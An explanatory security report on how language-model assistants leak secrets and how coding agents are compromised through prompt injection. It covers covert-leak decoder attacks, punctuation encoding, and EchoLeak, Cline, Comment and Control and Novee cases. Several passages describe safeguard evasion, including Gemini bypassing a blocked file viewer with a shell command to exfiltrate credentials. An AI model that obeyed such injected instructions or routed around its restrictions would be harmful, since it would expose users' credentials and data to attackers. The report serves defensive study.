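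The 82% came from an adaptive attack. The attacker first asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, and the decoder guesses the secret's first digit from the list. The attacker then asks for 100 numbers that begin with that digit, and repeats this process until the decoder has guessed all four digits. With fixed requests, recovery from Opus was 44%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive version lowered recovery from 44% to 23%. The results are consistent with the arithmetic above, because a list of 100 numbers can carry far more than one bit.

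Collecting the answers used to train the decoder for the four-digit adaptive attack took 200,000 requests, which cost about $5,000 for Opus at list prices. The attacker sends those requests to the public model, where the victim cannot see them, and pays only once because the same decoder works against every user of that model. The victim's assistant receives only a few requests for random numbers.

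Replies can reveal a secret number even after their digits are removed. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues gave models one-digit secrets, sent them requests that real people had made to a chatbot, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder using a numerical summary of each reply's meaning recovered Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, decoding from reply length worked best, recovering the secret 41% of the time.

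They also tested whether emails that Opus wrote for a user reveal which of the user's stored memories were in the context. Their decoder flagged 64% of the memories that were present, but also 32% of those that were absent. A judge that looked only for memories mentioned in the text found 8%, with a 2.4% false-alarm rate. The test covered only one user profile, and the decoder's many false alarms would make it unreliable for determining whether any one memory was present.

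A separate experiment used prompt injection, so its results don't apply to harmless requests. The target was a personal assistant with a random nine-digit US Social Security number in one of its files. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed the number in about 350 direct requests each. The attacker instead injected an instruction to encode each digit in the punctuation of the assistant's reply. The attacker recovered the first digit in 68 of 70 trials with Claude and 62 of 70 with Gemini, and also recovered the other eight digits in 52 of those 68 trials and 29 of those 62. This is a transformed disclosure. Claude also disclosed the number in plain form in 69 of the 70 trials, by writing it out before encoding it.

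### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak protected numbers in harmless answers because they avoid writing them. They call this suppression and define it as

> suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^(−N),

where P(secret) is the share of the N-digit numbers in a model's replies that equal the secret. Suppression is 0 if the secret turns up as often as chance predicts, and 1 if it never does. For a two-digit secret, chance is 1%. Opus's suppression was 0.63, so it wrote the secret about 0.37% of the time.

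This is a weaker form of the missing digit, and it may be enough to explain the results for short secrets. For longer ones, a single missing number cannot explain them. A list of 100 numbers leaves out nearly all of the 10,000 four-digit values, so the absence of 7342 means almost nothing. The decoder must first detect some broader pattern, perhaps a shortage of numbers that resemble the secret. In the adaptive attack, only ten values then remain once the attacker has the first three digits, and a list of 100 numbers will show which of them the model avoids.

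If the proposal is right, a decoder should recover the protected number and no other. Fairoze and colleagues put other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoder recovered these no more often than chance, but it recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of six models.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. The decoder got 64% of the digits of Opus's two-digit secrets right under a long, formal confidentiality policy, 43% under the standard instruction, and 5%, which is below chance, under a single line that asked the model to keep the secret private. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about 70% under nearly every wording. The decoder was trained only on the standard instruction, so part of the drop under the single line could come from testing it on a different instruction. That doesn't explain the rise under the formal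 policy. Each figure comes from only ten secrets.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. The pattern doesn't hold among the leaky models, since GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Opus but leaked less. Suppression is therefore a plausible cause of the leaks, with some good evidence, but the experiments don't rule out other causes.

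If it is right, developers face a tradeoff. In the email test by Evertz and colleagues, an instruction prevented most plain disclosures until the attacker adapted, so leaving it out would be a mistake in many products. But a forceful instruction that names a short number may make the number easier to infer from other answers.

### What the attack requires

The attacker must know the length of the secret, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. They must also know which model the victim uses and be able to query it freely, although a decoder trained on one model partly works on some others. Finally, the deployment must single out the value it protects, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid, which leaves the decoder with nothing to decode.

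Fairoze and colleagues report that two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never did better than chance at four digits or more. This seems to refer to accuracy on the whole number, because they also report first-digit accuracy above 30% at eight digits for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which would include Grok 4.1 Fast.

A more crowded context makes the attack much harder. In the test with other four-digit numbers nearby, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the exact secret between 0.3% and 2.3% of the time, depending on how prominent the secret was and how much else the context held. Those rates are 30 to more than 200 times chance, but far below the 82% in the other test. The two tests differed in more than the extra numbers, so the drop does not measure the effect of clutter alone. Still, the 82% is not an estimate of the risk to a PIN somewhere in a long file of notes.

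Fairoze and colleagues did not test long random keys or secrets in free text. Their best decoder already got most of the digits wrong at eight digits, and a 128-bit key holds almost five times as much information. The paper gives no reason to think that an attacker can reconstruct an access token from a list of random numbers. The practical danger is that the model outputs the token, either verbatim or in a transformed form, and the token's length offers little protection against that.

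### Whether output filters solve the problem

An output filter is software that inspects a model's reply before anyone else sees it. It works well when the model states a secret plainly, because a program that searches for a known string will find it however the attacker phrased the request. Such a search could have caught Claude writing out the Social Security number in 69 of 70 trials, but it would have found nothing in Gemini's replies.

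Transformed secrets are harder to catch, because the filter has to recognise every form an attacker might request. In the SaTML competition, the defenders knew the exact six characters they were protecting, and their filters still failed. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be even harder for material with no fixed wording, such as other customers' data. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate replies.

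A filter can itself leak the secret, because its behaviour depends on the secret. Some teams in the competition used the defence to check their guesses, since the reply could change when it contained the real string. If a filter blocks any reply that contains a four-digit code, and the attacker can get the model to write out chosen numbers, then whether a reply is blocked reveals whether the code was among them. The attacker can halve the candidates each time and find the code in at most 14 replies. A long key resists this search because no reply can list half of its possible values, but if the filter also blocks fragments of the key, the attacker can test the fragments one at a time.

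A filter that searches the output for the secret cannot catch a leak in which the secret only influences what the model writes, and it may make the leak worse. If the filter deletes 7342 from every list of random numbers, the code never appears, and suppression reaches 1 even if the model was not avoiding the number. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the model's outputs nearly independent of the protected value, which is an approximate form of non-interference. For a short number, they suggest training the model to write the secret as often as any other value. They know of no comparable method for secrets in ordinary language.

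Filters also inspect one output at a time. Štorek and colleagues point out that information that passes a check can still affect what an agent does later, for example through a note it saves and rereads. They propose measuring this influence directly. Their method slightly alters the model's internal representation of one passage in the context, measures how far the next-token probabilities move, and computes a bound, in bits, on how much the output reveals about the alteration. In tests on several agent benchmarks, the method caught nearly all of the harmful flows, and a second model then helped to separate them from acceptable ones. The mathematical guarantee covers only small alterations around a given prompt, and swapping one password for another is too large a change, so the method is better suited to detecting leaks than to proving that there are none.

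### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers in its risk list entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a secret or a security control. It recommends keeping passwords, keys and similar data in systems that the model cannot directly access. It also prefers an independent check on outputs to an instruction, because a model may not always follow its instructions. The experiments support that preference, although a check does not guarantee that a secret stays hidden.

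Like Microsoft, OWASP judges a leaked prompt by what it contained, but it also considers what the prompt was supposed to enforce. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A customer who learns the figure gains little if the bank's own software enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, an attacker may get past it without seeing the wording, since anyone can discover such rules by watching what the chatbot refuses.

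The advice suits credentials, which attackers have stolen from real agents. A model rarely needs to read them, so a separate service can hold them instead. The advice is harder to apply to private data that the task requires. If the user wants the model to summarise a medical letter, the letter has to be in the context.

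## What unrestricted code execution gives an attacker

Moving a password out of the context stops the model from repeating it in a reply, but doesn't protect it from programs that the model writes and runs on the machine holding the password. If the appliance company's developer moved the database password from the assistant's instructions to a file on the server, the assistant's Python programs, including any that an attacker's ticket led the model to write, could still open that file.

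### From text to a running process

When a model uses a code tool, it writes a program. The harness passes the program to an interpreter, such as Python's, and the operating system starts a process, a running program that belongs to a user account. Unless the developer arranges otherwise, this is the account the harness uses. When the process tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account has permission, but not who wrote the program or why.

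The attacker's code can read and change any file that the account running it can. On a server, those files may include the application's own code and settings. On a developer's computer, they usually include source code, saved logins and personal documents.

The process also inherits environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often store access tokens there to keep them out of the source code. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) points out that most applications built on language models keep their OpenAI key in an environment variable on the server. An attacker can print the key with a one-line program and then use OpenAI's models at the company's expense.

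The process can usually connect to the internet and to internal machines that accept connections from the server but not from outsiders. Some internal services require no password because their developers assumed that only trusted programs could reach them.

A server rented from a cloud provider often has its own identity, with permission to read certain storage or start other machines. Any program on the server can request temporary credentials for that identity, so an attacker who runs code there may get into the company's cloud storage even if nobody saved a password on the server.

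These secrets can leak without entering the context, as with the password file in Ye and colleagues' test. In the threat model, s stands only for the secrets in the context, so let r stand for everything else that the process can read. Before any code runs, the model has received nothing from r, so its output has the same distribution whatever r contains. The output therefore satisfies non-interference for r, but r can still leak. If the output y is a program, its effect E(y) can depend on r, because the program can open a file by name and send away contents that the model never received.

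### The LangChain calculator

Language models of early 2023 often got arithmetic wrong, but they could write short programs that got it right. LangChain, one of the toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic later audited, had a component that answered maths questions this way. It prompted the model to turn a question into Python, ran the result with a built-in function that executes any Python code, and returned the answer.

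MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, states that in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, prompt injection could make this component execute arbitrary code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. An attacker needed no account and no action by anyone else. CISA recorded no known exploitation.

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a risk guide for companies and public authorities, describes an attack on the same kind of design. A website accepts maths problems in ordinary language, and an attacker words one so that the model writes code to encrypt the site's database or return its contents.

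LangChain's developers wanted a calculator, but they stated that purpose only in the prompt, and the function that ran the model's output would run any Python program. A component that accepted only numbers and arithmetic signs could have handled many of the same questions. An attacker could at worst have used it to get a wrong answer or tie up the processor with an enormous calculation.

### How common the flaw was

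Liu and colleagues searched for this kind of flaw in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. Their software started from functions that execute code and traced the calls backwards until it reached a function that accepts a user's input. It found 51 such paths, and the researchers confirmed that 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. The paths were short, averaging between two and six function calls depending on the framework.

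They counted 20 vulnerabilities: 19 allowed code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Five were in LangChain 0.0.232, a later version than those with the calculator flaw. The paper describes the 20 as spread across 11 frameworks, but its breakdown lists none for one of them, Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT was an early agent that ran its code in a container, an environment partly separated from the rest of the machine.

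The researchers then attacked 51 public web applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. In some, the model made up convincing output without running any code. To detect this, the researchers asked for results that a model cannot work out unaided, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length code computed from the text).

| Result | Applications, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Any successful attack | 17 |
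| Code execution | 16 |
| Lasting remote control of the server | 14 |
| Access to the root account, which can read and change everything on the machine | 4 |

The remaining successful attack was an SQL injection. Two of the four applications in the last row were already running as root, so the attacker needed no further privileges.

The one-in-three success rate does not describe web applications in general, because the researchers chose applications that were likely to be weak. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they had found, but only three of the other 27. Most failures had little to do with security, since 13 applications malfunctioned and ten could not run code. Only two had a protection that stopped the attack. The models were also early, so success rates today could be quite different. But once the code ran, what it could reach depended on the server,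 not the model.

An attacker who controls the server can also harm the application's other users. On their own copy of a real application, Liu and colleagues changed the main program file so that it recorded the OpenAI key that each later user entered. The application otherwise worked normally, so users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Code execution through other tools

A developer who doesn't give the model a code tool can still expose the machine. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines applications that pass model output to ordinary web software with traditional flaws. Because it focuses on those flaws, it excludes tools that run model-written code directly. It argues that the model usually doesn't create the flaw, but gives an attacker a new way to reach it.

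In one example, an agent's harness passed the model's replies to a template engine, which is software that fills in web pages. The engine evaluated any expressions in a reply, so an attacker who got the model to write a suitable expression could run commands on the server.

The security company Snyk documented another case in a tool for managing Amazon's cloud services. The tool accepted Amazon's management commands but failed to block an extra system command added to the end of one. Such tools often run on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't connect to them, but an attacker could plant an instruction in a shared project file. When the developer asked an assistant to list some cloud storage, with that file in its context, the assistant would add the attacker's command to the request. The command would run with the tool's authority, including any cloud credentials the developer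 had given it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application, TicketOracle, to measure how a model can misuse a server's network access. It answers questions about concerts using a tool that fetches any web address. An administrative service on the same machine lists and deletes users. This service requires no password and accepts connections only from that machine, so the tool can reach it even though outsiders cannot.

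Tests in April 2026 covered seven models, with ten attempts at each kind of attack. Llama 3.3 carried out all 40 direct requests, including requests to delete a user. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fetched the user-deletion address in all ten attempts but refused every request to an address whose reply was empty. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never carried out an attack. The ten attempts are not independent, because they took place in one conversation, where an early refusal may make later ones more likely.

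Adding a list of permitted addresses to the prompt stopped every direct attack, but a hostile concert review still got Llama to fetch the user records in all ten attempts, up from six without the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the list amplified the attack on Llama. However, they had also rewritten the review to get round the list, which may explain the increase.

### What a shell does to a restricted file viewer

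Adding one general tool can make the limits on all the others useless. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described an example in Antigravity, a code editor in which Google's Gemini model works as an agent. Programmers often keep credentials in a file that they list in .gitignore to exclude it from the code they share. Antigravity's default settings blocked its file viewer from opening any file listed there.

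In the demonstration, a user asked for help with a business software product and gave Gemini a link to a guide they had found online. The guide contained an instruction in tiny type to collect code and credentials. Gemini tried the file viewer, which blocked access to the credentials file. It then printed the file with a shell command, added the contents to a web address the attacker was monitoring, and had a browser agent open that address. The attacker received the user's Amazon cloud credentials and pieces of private code.

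Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes Gemini's reasoning log, which records that the .gitignore restriction had blocked the model's file tools and lists a shell command as a possible alternative. According to PromptArmor, the workaround came from Gemini rather than the hidden text, so the attacker did not need to know about the restriction.

The restriction failed because only the viewer enforced it. The operating system still allowed the user's account to read the file, and the shell ran under that account. An agent can access anything that any of its tools can access, so blocking access through one tool helps only if no other tool provides the same access. A shell with the account's full authority can access nearly everything the other tools can.

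PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, showed one attack and gave no success rate. The attack needed the browser feature to be on, but the company says it found three other ways to send data out that did not need it. PromptArmor used the recommended settings, under which Gemini decides when to ask for approval. Google warned new users about data theft and, according to Willison, already listed it as a known issue. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) shows that in June 2026 Antigravity's terminal could still be used to read environment variables as part of another data theft.

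### Lists of forbidden commands

A developer who keeps the shell will find it hard to block its dangerous uses, because a programming language offers many ways to do the same thing. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables by having a model write Python, restricted the keywords and functions that the code could use. Liu and colleagues got round the restrictions by using standard Python features to reach the blocked functions. After LlamaIndex's developers fixed a similar flaw, the researchers bypassed the fix through a third-party library that the code could still use.

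A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because an agent needs some commands that run other code. For example, a coding agent has to run a project's tests. A test is a program, so whoever writes the test file chooses what runs, even though the command that starts the tests stays the same.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, also implies that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever send a particular file away. A checker can reject every program it cannot verify as safe, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

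Allowing only a few operations is a stronger approach, but it fails if any of them can do more than it appears to. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Antigravity's tool for finding files by name passed the model's search pattern to another program without checking it properly. An attacker could add options for that program to the pattern and use them to run arbitrary code. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's most restrictive setting, which limits network access and confines commands to a sandbox. According to CyberScoop, the attack also used the agent's permission to create files, and a patch has since fixed the flaw.

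### Files that run later

Permission to write files can also amount to code execution. When a shell starts, it reads a file of commands and runs them, and many code editors have similar files for each project. If an attacker can get an agent to add commands to one of these files, those commands will run the next time somebody opens the program, with that person's permissions, even if the agent has no access to a shell.

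Auto-GPT had this kind of weakness even though it ran in a container. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers had already escaped the container by overwriting its configuration file.

*Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, describes a similar problem in Antigravity. Mindgard found the problem within a day of the product's launch. A malicious project could plant code that ran every time the user later started the editor, even with no project open. Uninstalling and reinstalling Antigravity did not remove the code.

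Some tools ask the user to approve a project before running anything in it, but the project can change afterwards. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports this problem in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respectively. Once a user had approved a folder, the agents could load changed configuration files from it without asking again. An attacker who took over one colleague's account could therefore change a shared file and run code on everyone else's machine. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the content that will run, so a changed file needs new approval.

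### Reviewing a library with a coding agent

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated that asking a coding agent to check a library for security problems can compromise the machine the agent runs on. The researchers copied geopy, an open-source library for looking up places on a map, and added several files, including a malicious program that the library's own code never ran. When they asked coding agents to perform security testing on the copy, the agents ran the program without asking the user for permission.

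| Agent | Versions | Setting | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | auto-mode | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | auto-review | GPT-5.5 |

In both settings, an automatic classifier decides which actions can proceed without a person's approval. The researchers ran the agents on Linux, directly or in a container, with no plug-ins or special configuration. They developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified the added files as not belonging to the original library but ran the program anyway.

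The AI Now Institute says it successfully repeated the attack many times, but gives no success rate. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible with these versions, but not how often it would work. The demonstration also ends once the program runs, and the researchers didn't try to gain higher privileges, move to other machines or escape from a sandbox. On a developer's ordinary computer, an attacker might not need to, because the program could already read the developer's files and use their saved credentials.

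To use this attack, someone has to get malicious files into a library that the victim will review. This is plausible because attackers have repeatedly taken over open-source packages and added harmful code. If a company has an agent check every update for such code, running the check would trigger the attack.

The institute advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or access security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on. It also says the weakness leaves "unmitigable pathways" to code execution, but the demonstration doesn't show that they are unmitigable. An agent that could only read the files couldn't have run the program, and if the agent had a shell inside an isolated machine, it would have run the program but the attacker would have gained much less.

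### An empty, disconnected environment

How much damage a program can do depends on where it runs. The comparison below assumes that the isolated environment works as intended and contains no secrets.

| | Developer's machine | Empty, disconnected environment |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code, saved logins, personal documents | Only the files for the task |
| Credentials | Environment variables, keys, cloud identity | None |
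| Network | The internet and the company's internal services | None |
| After the task | Start-up files and later sessions | Nothing, if the harness deletes the environment |

The two protected applications that Liu and colleagues found instead ran the code in the visitor's browser. An attacker who types in a hostile request therefore runs the resulting code on their own computer. If the request comes from a document that somebody else opens, the code runs in that person's browser, which still blocks it from reaching most of that person's files.

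An isolated environment may have flaws. The AI Now Institute points to two published vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox and argues that code running inside a sandbox can search for a way to escape. Code that can't escape can still use up processor time and storage, and damage the task's files. If the harness reuses the environment for another customer, the code may also be able to read or alter that customer's files.

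Even if a program has no network access, the harness still returns its output to the model. If the task involves a confidential spreadsheet, code can print the spreadsheet's contents into the context, and the model may repeat them in a reply that the attacker can read. The output can also contain new instructions, which may lead the agent to use any tools it has outside the environment, such as one that sends email, on the attacker's behalf.

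Malicious code in a library could also interfere with the tests so that they all appear to pass. Even an agent that had done all its work in isolation would then tell the company that the library was safe. The company might install it on its real servers, where the code would run with access to customers' data.

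## Documented compromises of coding agents and assistants

Real products, as well as test applications, have combined text from strangers, broad authority and a way to send data out. Detailed public reports describe four cases from 2025 and 2026. In three, researchers attacked the products to show that they were vulnerable. In the fourth, somebody obtained a software company's publishing token and used it to release an unauthorised version of its program.

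Three of the cases took place on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Maintainers can set up jobs that GitHub runs automatically when this happens, and some use these jobs to have an AI agent answer the issue or review the change.

| | EchoLeak | Comment and Control | Novee's findings | Cline |
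|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | Researchers' demonstration | Researchers' demonstration | Researchers' demonstration on the vendors' own projects | Attack with real victims |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub | Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude, answering Cline's issues |
| Entry | An email | Titles, issues and comments | Issues and project files | An issue title |
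| Authority | The user's mail, files and chats | Commands, on a machine with keys and tokens | Commands, on a machine with keys and tokens | A shell, on a machine that shared stored files with the release job |
| Exit | An image address in the reply | Public comments, logs and a pull request | Published output and requests to an approved site | Probably a connection to the attacker's server |
| Loss | No known customer data | Keys and tokens in tests | Secrets from at least Anthropic's project | A publishing token, then about 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release |
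| Response | A fix on Microsoft's servers | Narrow fixes, no public advisories | Patches and changed trust rules | Cline removed the agent and changed how it publishes |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adding what it finds to the model's context. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email people who do. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could get data out by sending a single email.

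The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. The researchers got it past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). They also repeated the instructions under headings that employees might ask about, such as onboarding and leave, to make Copilot more likely to retrieve them. The victim had to ask Copilot about one of those subjects but did not have to open the email.

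Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers had it include an image in its reply, with the stolen data in the image's address. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request carries the address to whoever runs the server. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links and images, but it missed those written in an alternative way. Microsoft also restricted the page to images from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request.

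Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to read data it cannot read itself, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and the public learned of it in June. *EchoLeak* calls it the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, but also reports no sign of use outside research. Both claims can be true only if the researchers' own test counts as exfiltration. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, reproduces CISA's June entry, which lists no exploitation.

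### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. In December 2025 its maintainers set up Claude Opus 4.5 to answer new issues on the project's GitHub page. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. The harness copied the issue's title into the model's context and let it run shell commands.

The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, so it could read the code and write on issues but not change the code. The only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models. The publishing tokens belonged to a different job, which released a test version of Cline every night. However, both jobs used the same cache, which stores files so that GitHub's machines don't have to download them each time. An attacker who controlled the agent's shell could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them,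 and then run code in the job that held the tokens. The tokens for test versions also worked for ordinary releases.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route in late December (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times over the next five weeks without getting a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

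By then someone else had used the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue from 28 January, found in an archive of GitHub activity, whose title closely followed one of Khan's tests. Khan had not yet published his report, but his test project was public. The account that opened the issue was named to look like one of GitHub's own accounts. Cline's nightly jobs failed from 31 January to 3 February in a way that Khan took as a sign of cache tampering.

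On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan told the company, which replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Some of those may have been automated, so the number of people affected is unknown.

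The damage was small. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) states that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Endor Labs also rated the impact low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

There is strong but indirect evidence that the intruder got the token through the issue. The copied title and the failed jobs a few days later fit that explanation well. But Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the cache without presenting any record of the theft, and Khan calls the agent only the most obvious way in.

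Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials and no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. Rizwan describes giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which is close to the threat model's conclusion.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan described an attack that used GitHub both to send instructions to the agent and to return stolen data to the attacker. His report, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), covers three agents. He found the flaw in Anthropic's agent, then tested Google's and GitHub's with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

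Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review agent checks pull requests for security problems. Its harness copied the pull request's title into the model's context and started the model's tools with all of its own environment variables, including a key for Anthropic's models and a GitHub token. Guan put an instruction in a title, and the agent published both secrets in a comment as if they were a security finding. The secrets also appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could read them without leaving anything visible in the discussion. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by outsiders' pull requests, so this attack works only on projects that have chosen to supply them.

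Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment after researchers added misleading text to an issue and its comments.

GitHub's Copilot Agent had better protection. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned its changes for secrets before publishing them, and blocked connections to sites that weren't on an approved list. Guan got past all three protections. The shell could still read the variables from other processes on the machine, and encoding the variables hid them from the scanner. The agent then published the encoded text, which contained four credentials, in a pull request. The network rules allowed this because the agent has to send its work to GitHub. The attack required a person to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal view did not display the attacker's instruction.

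Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command he had used. It told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan replied that other commands reveal the same information. He told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it, paid $500 and called the weakness an architectural limitation. GitHub had published plans in March to narrow access to secrets and add a firewall for outgoing connections, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

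None of the three companies published an advisory or a catalogue entry for the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. A maintainer running an older version might therefore not know to update it.

### Novee Security's findings

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents on their vendors' own GitHub projects, in the configurations the vendors supply. He described the work in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* and demonstrated it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

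SC Media reported that an instruction hidden in an issue could make Anthropic's Claude Code run code on the machine that hosted the job, which exposed access tokens and allowed changes to the project. Anthropic patched this and paid Meged, who had reported the flaw, but he then found another way through. One later attack hid data in requests to Hugging Face, an approved site. Meged says that by the last round he was recovering secrets without connecting to an attacker, writing anything or leaving anything in the logs. He says each patch closed the hole he had reported, and he doesn't blame careless repairs. But he could also learn from each patch where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next.

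Meged used Google's Gemini CLI with the settings that Google recommends for jobs that handle strangers' text. The program failed to enforce one of the restrictions when it ran a command. It also ran code before its sandbox started, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*. Google's advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, has a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. In response, Google changed what the program trusts when nobody is present to approve its actions.

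In OpenAI's Codex, the problem arose in multi-stage jobs, where one stage could write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, and the next would treat the file as trusted. An attacker's text could therefore carry over from one stage to the next. OpenAI tightened its own project's jobs and now documents the file as untrusted input, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026).

Accounts of what Meged obtained vary. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, says secrets were stolen from the vendors' own projects, while Help Net Security names Anthropic's. eSecurity Planet lists credential theft as the risk for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and persistent injected instructions as the risk for Codex.

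### Whether injection was only the delivery

Meged argues that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in all his attacks, and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness decided what to trust. For example, a harness may approve a command because it only reads data, then publish the command's output by default. Each decision seems reasonable, but together they expose whatever the command read. Meged wants each part of a harness to recheck something before using it, rather than rely on an earlier decision that it was safe.

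If the flaws are in the harness, removing one permission should have prevented each loss, even if the model still read the attacker's text and obeyed it.

Cline is the clearest case, because its agent sorted bug reports and didn't need a shell. Without one, an issue title could not easily have led to code running in the release job. Khan recommended removing the shell and the tools for writing and editing files, which can also lead to code execution. Separating the release job from the shared cache would also have protected the publishing tokens, even if an attacker fully controlled the shell. This danger was hard to see from the agent's own permissions, because the tokens were in the release job.

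Microsoft could have prevented the EchoLeak attack by stopping the page from loading images at addresses the model had written and by blocking outside links. If it had blocked only the images, the attack could still have worked when a victim clicked a link. Copilot can answer most questions about somebody's mail without such images or links. Removing Copilot's access to the mail would also have prevented the attack, but users would have lost much of what they use it for. Ravia says that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack, which left the decision to Microsoft.

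The agents in Comment and Control are harder to fix this way. Guan points out that a security reviewer can do much of its work without a shell. But the operating system also presents other processes' environment variables as files, so Anthropic would also have had to restrict the agent's file reader to the project's files. Copilot Agent needs a shell to write and test code, but it did not need to inspect the processes that held the credentials, and removing that ability would have prevented the loss. GitHub had tried to protect the credentials with its filter, but the filter covered only the shell's own variables, so the agent could still read those of other processes. Removing permission to comment would have stopped Google's agent from publishing its key, but the agent needs that permission to reply to issues.

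Novee's findings complicate the test because the operator of Gemini CLI had already removed a permission, and the program ignored the setting. With Claude Code, blocking the routes for sending data out one at a time did not end the attacks, but keeping the secrets off the machine would have left none to steal through the remaining routes. For Codex, denying the first stage write access to AGENTS.md would have kept the attacker's text out of that file.

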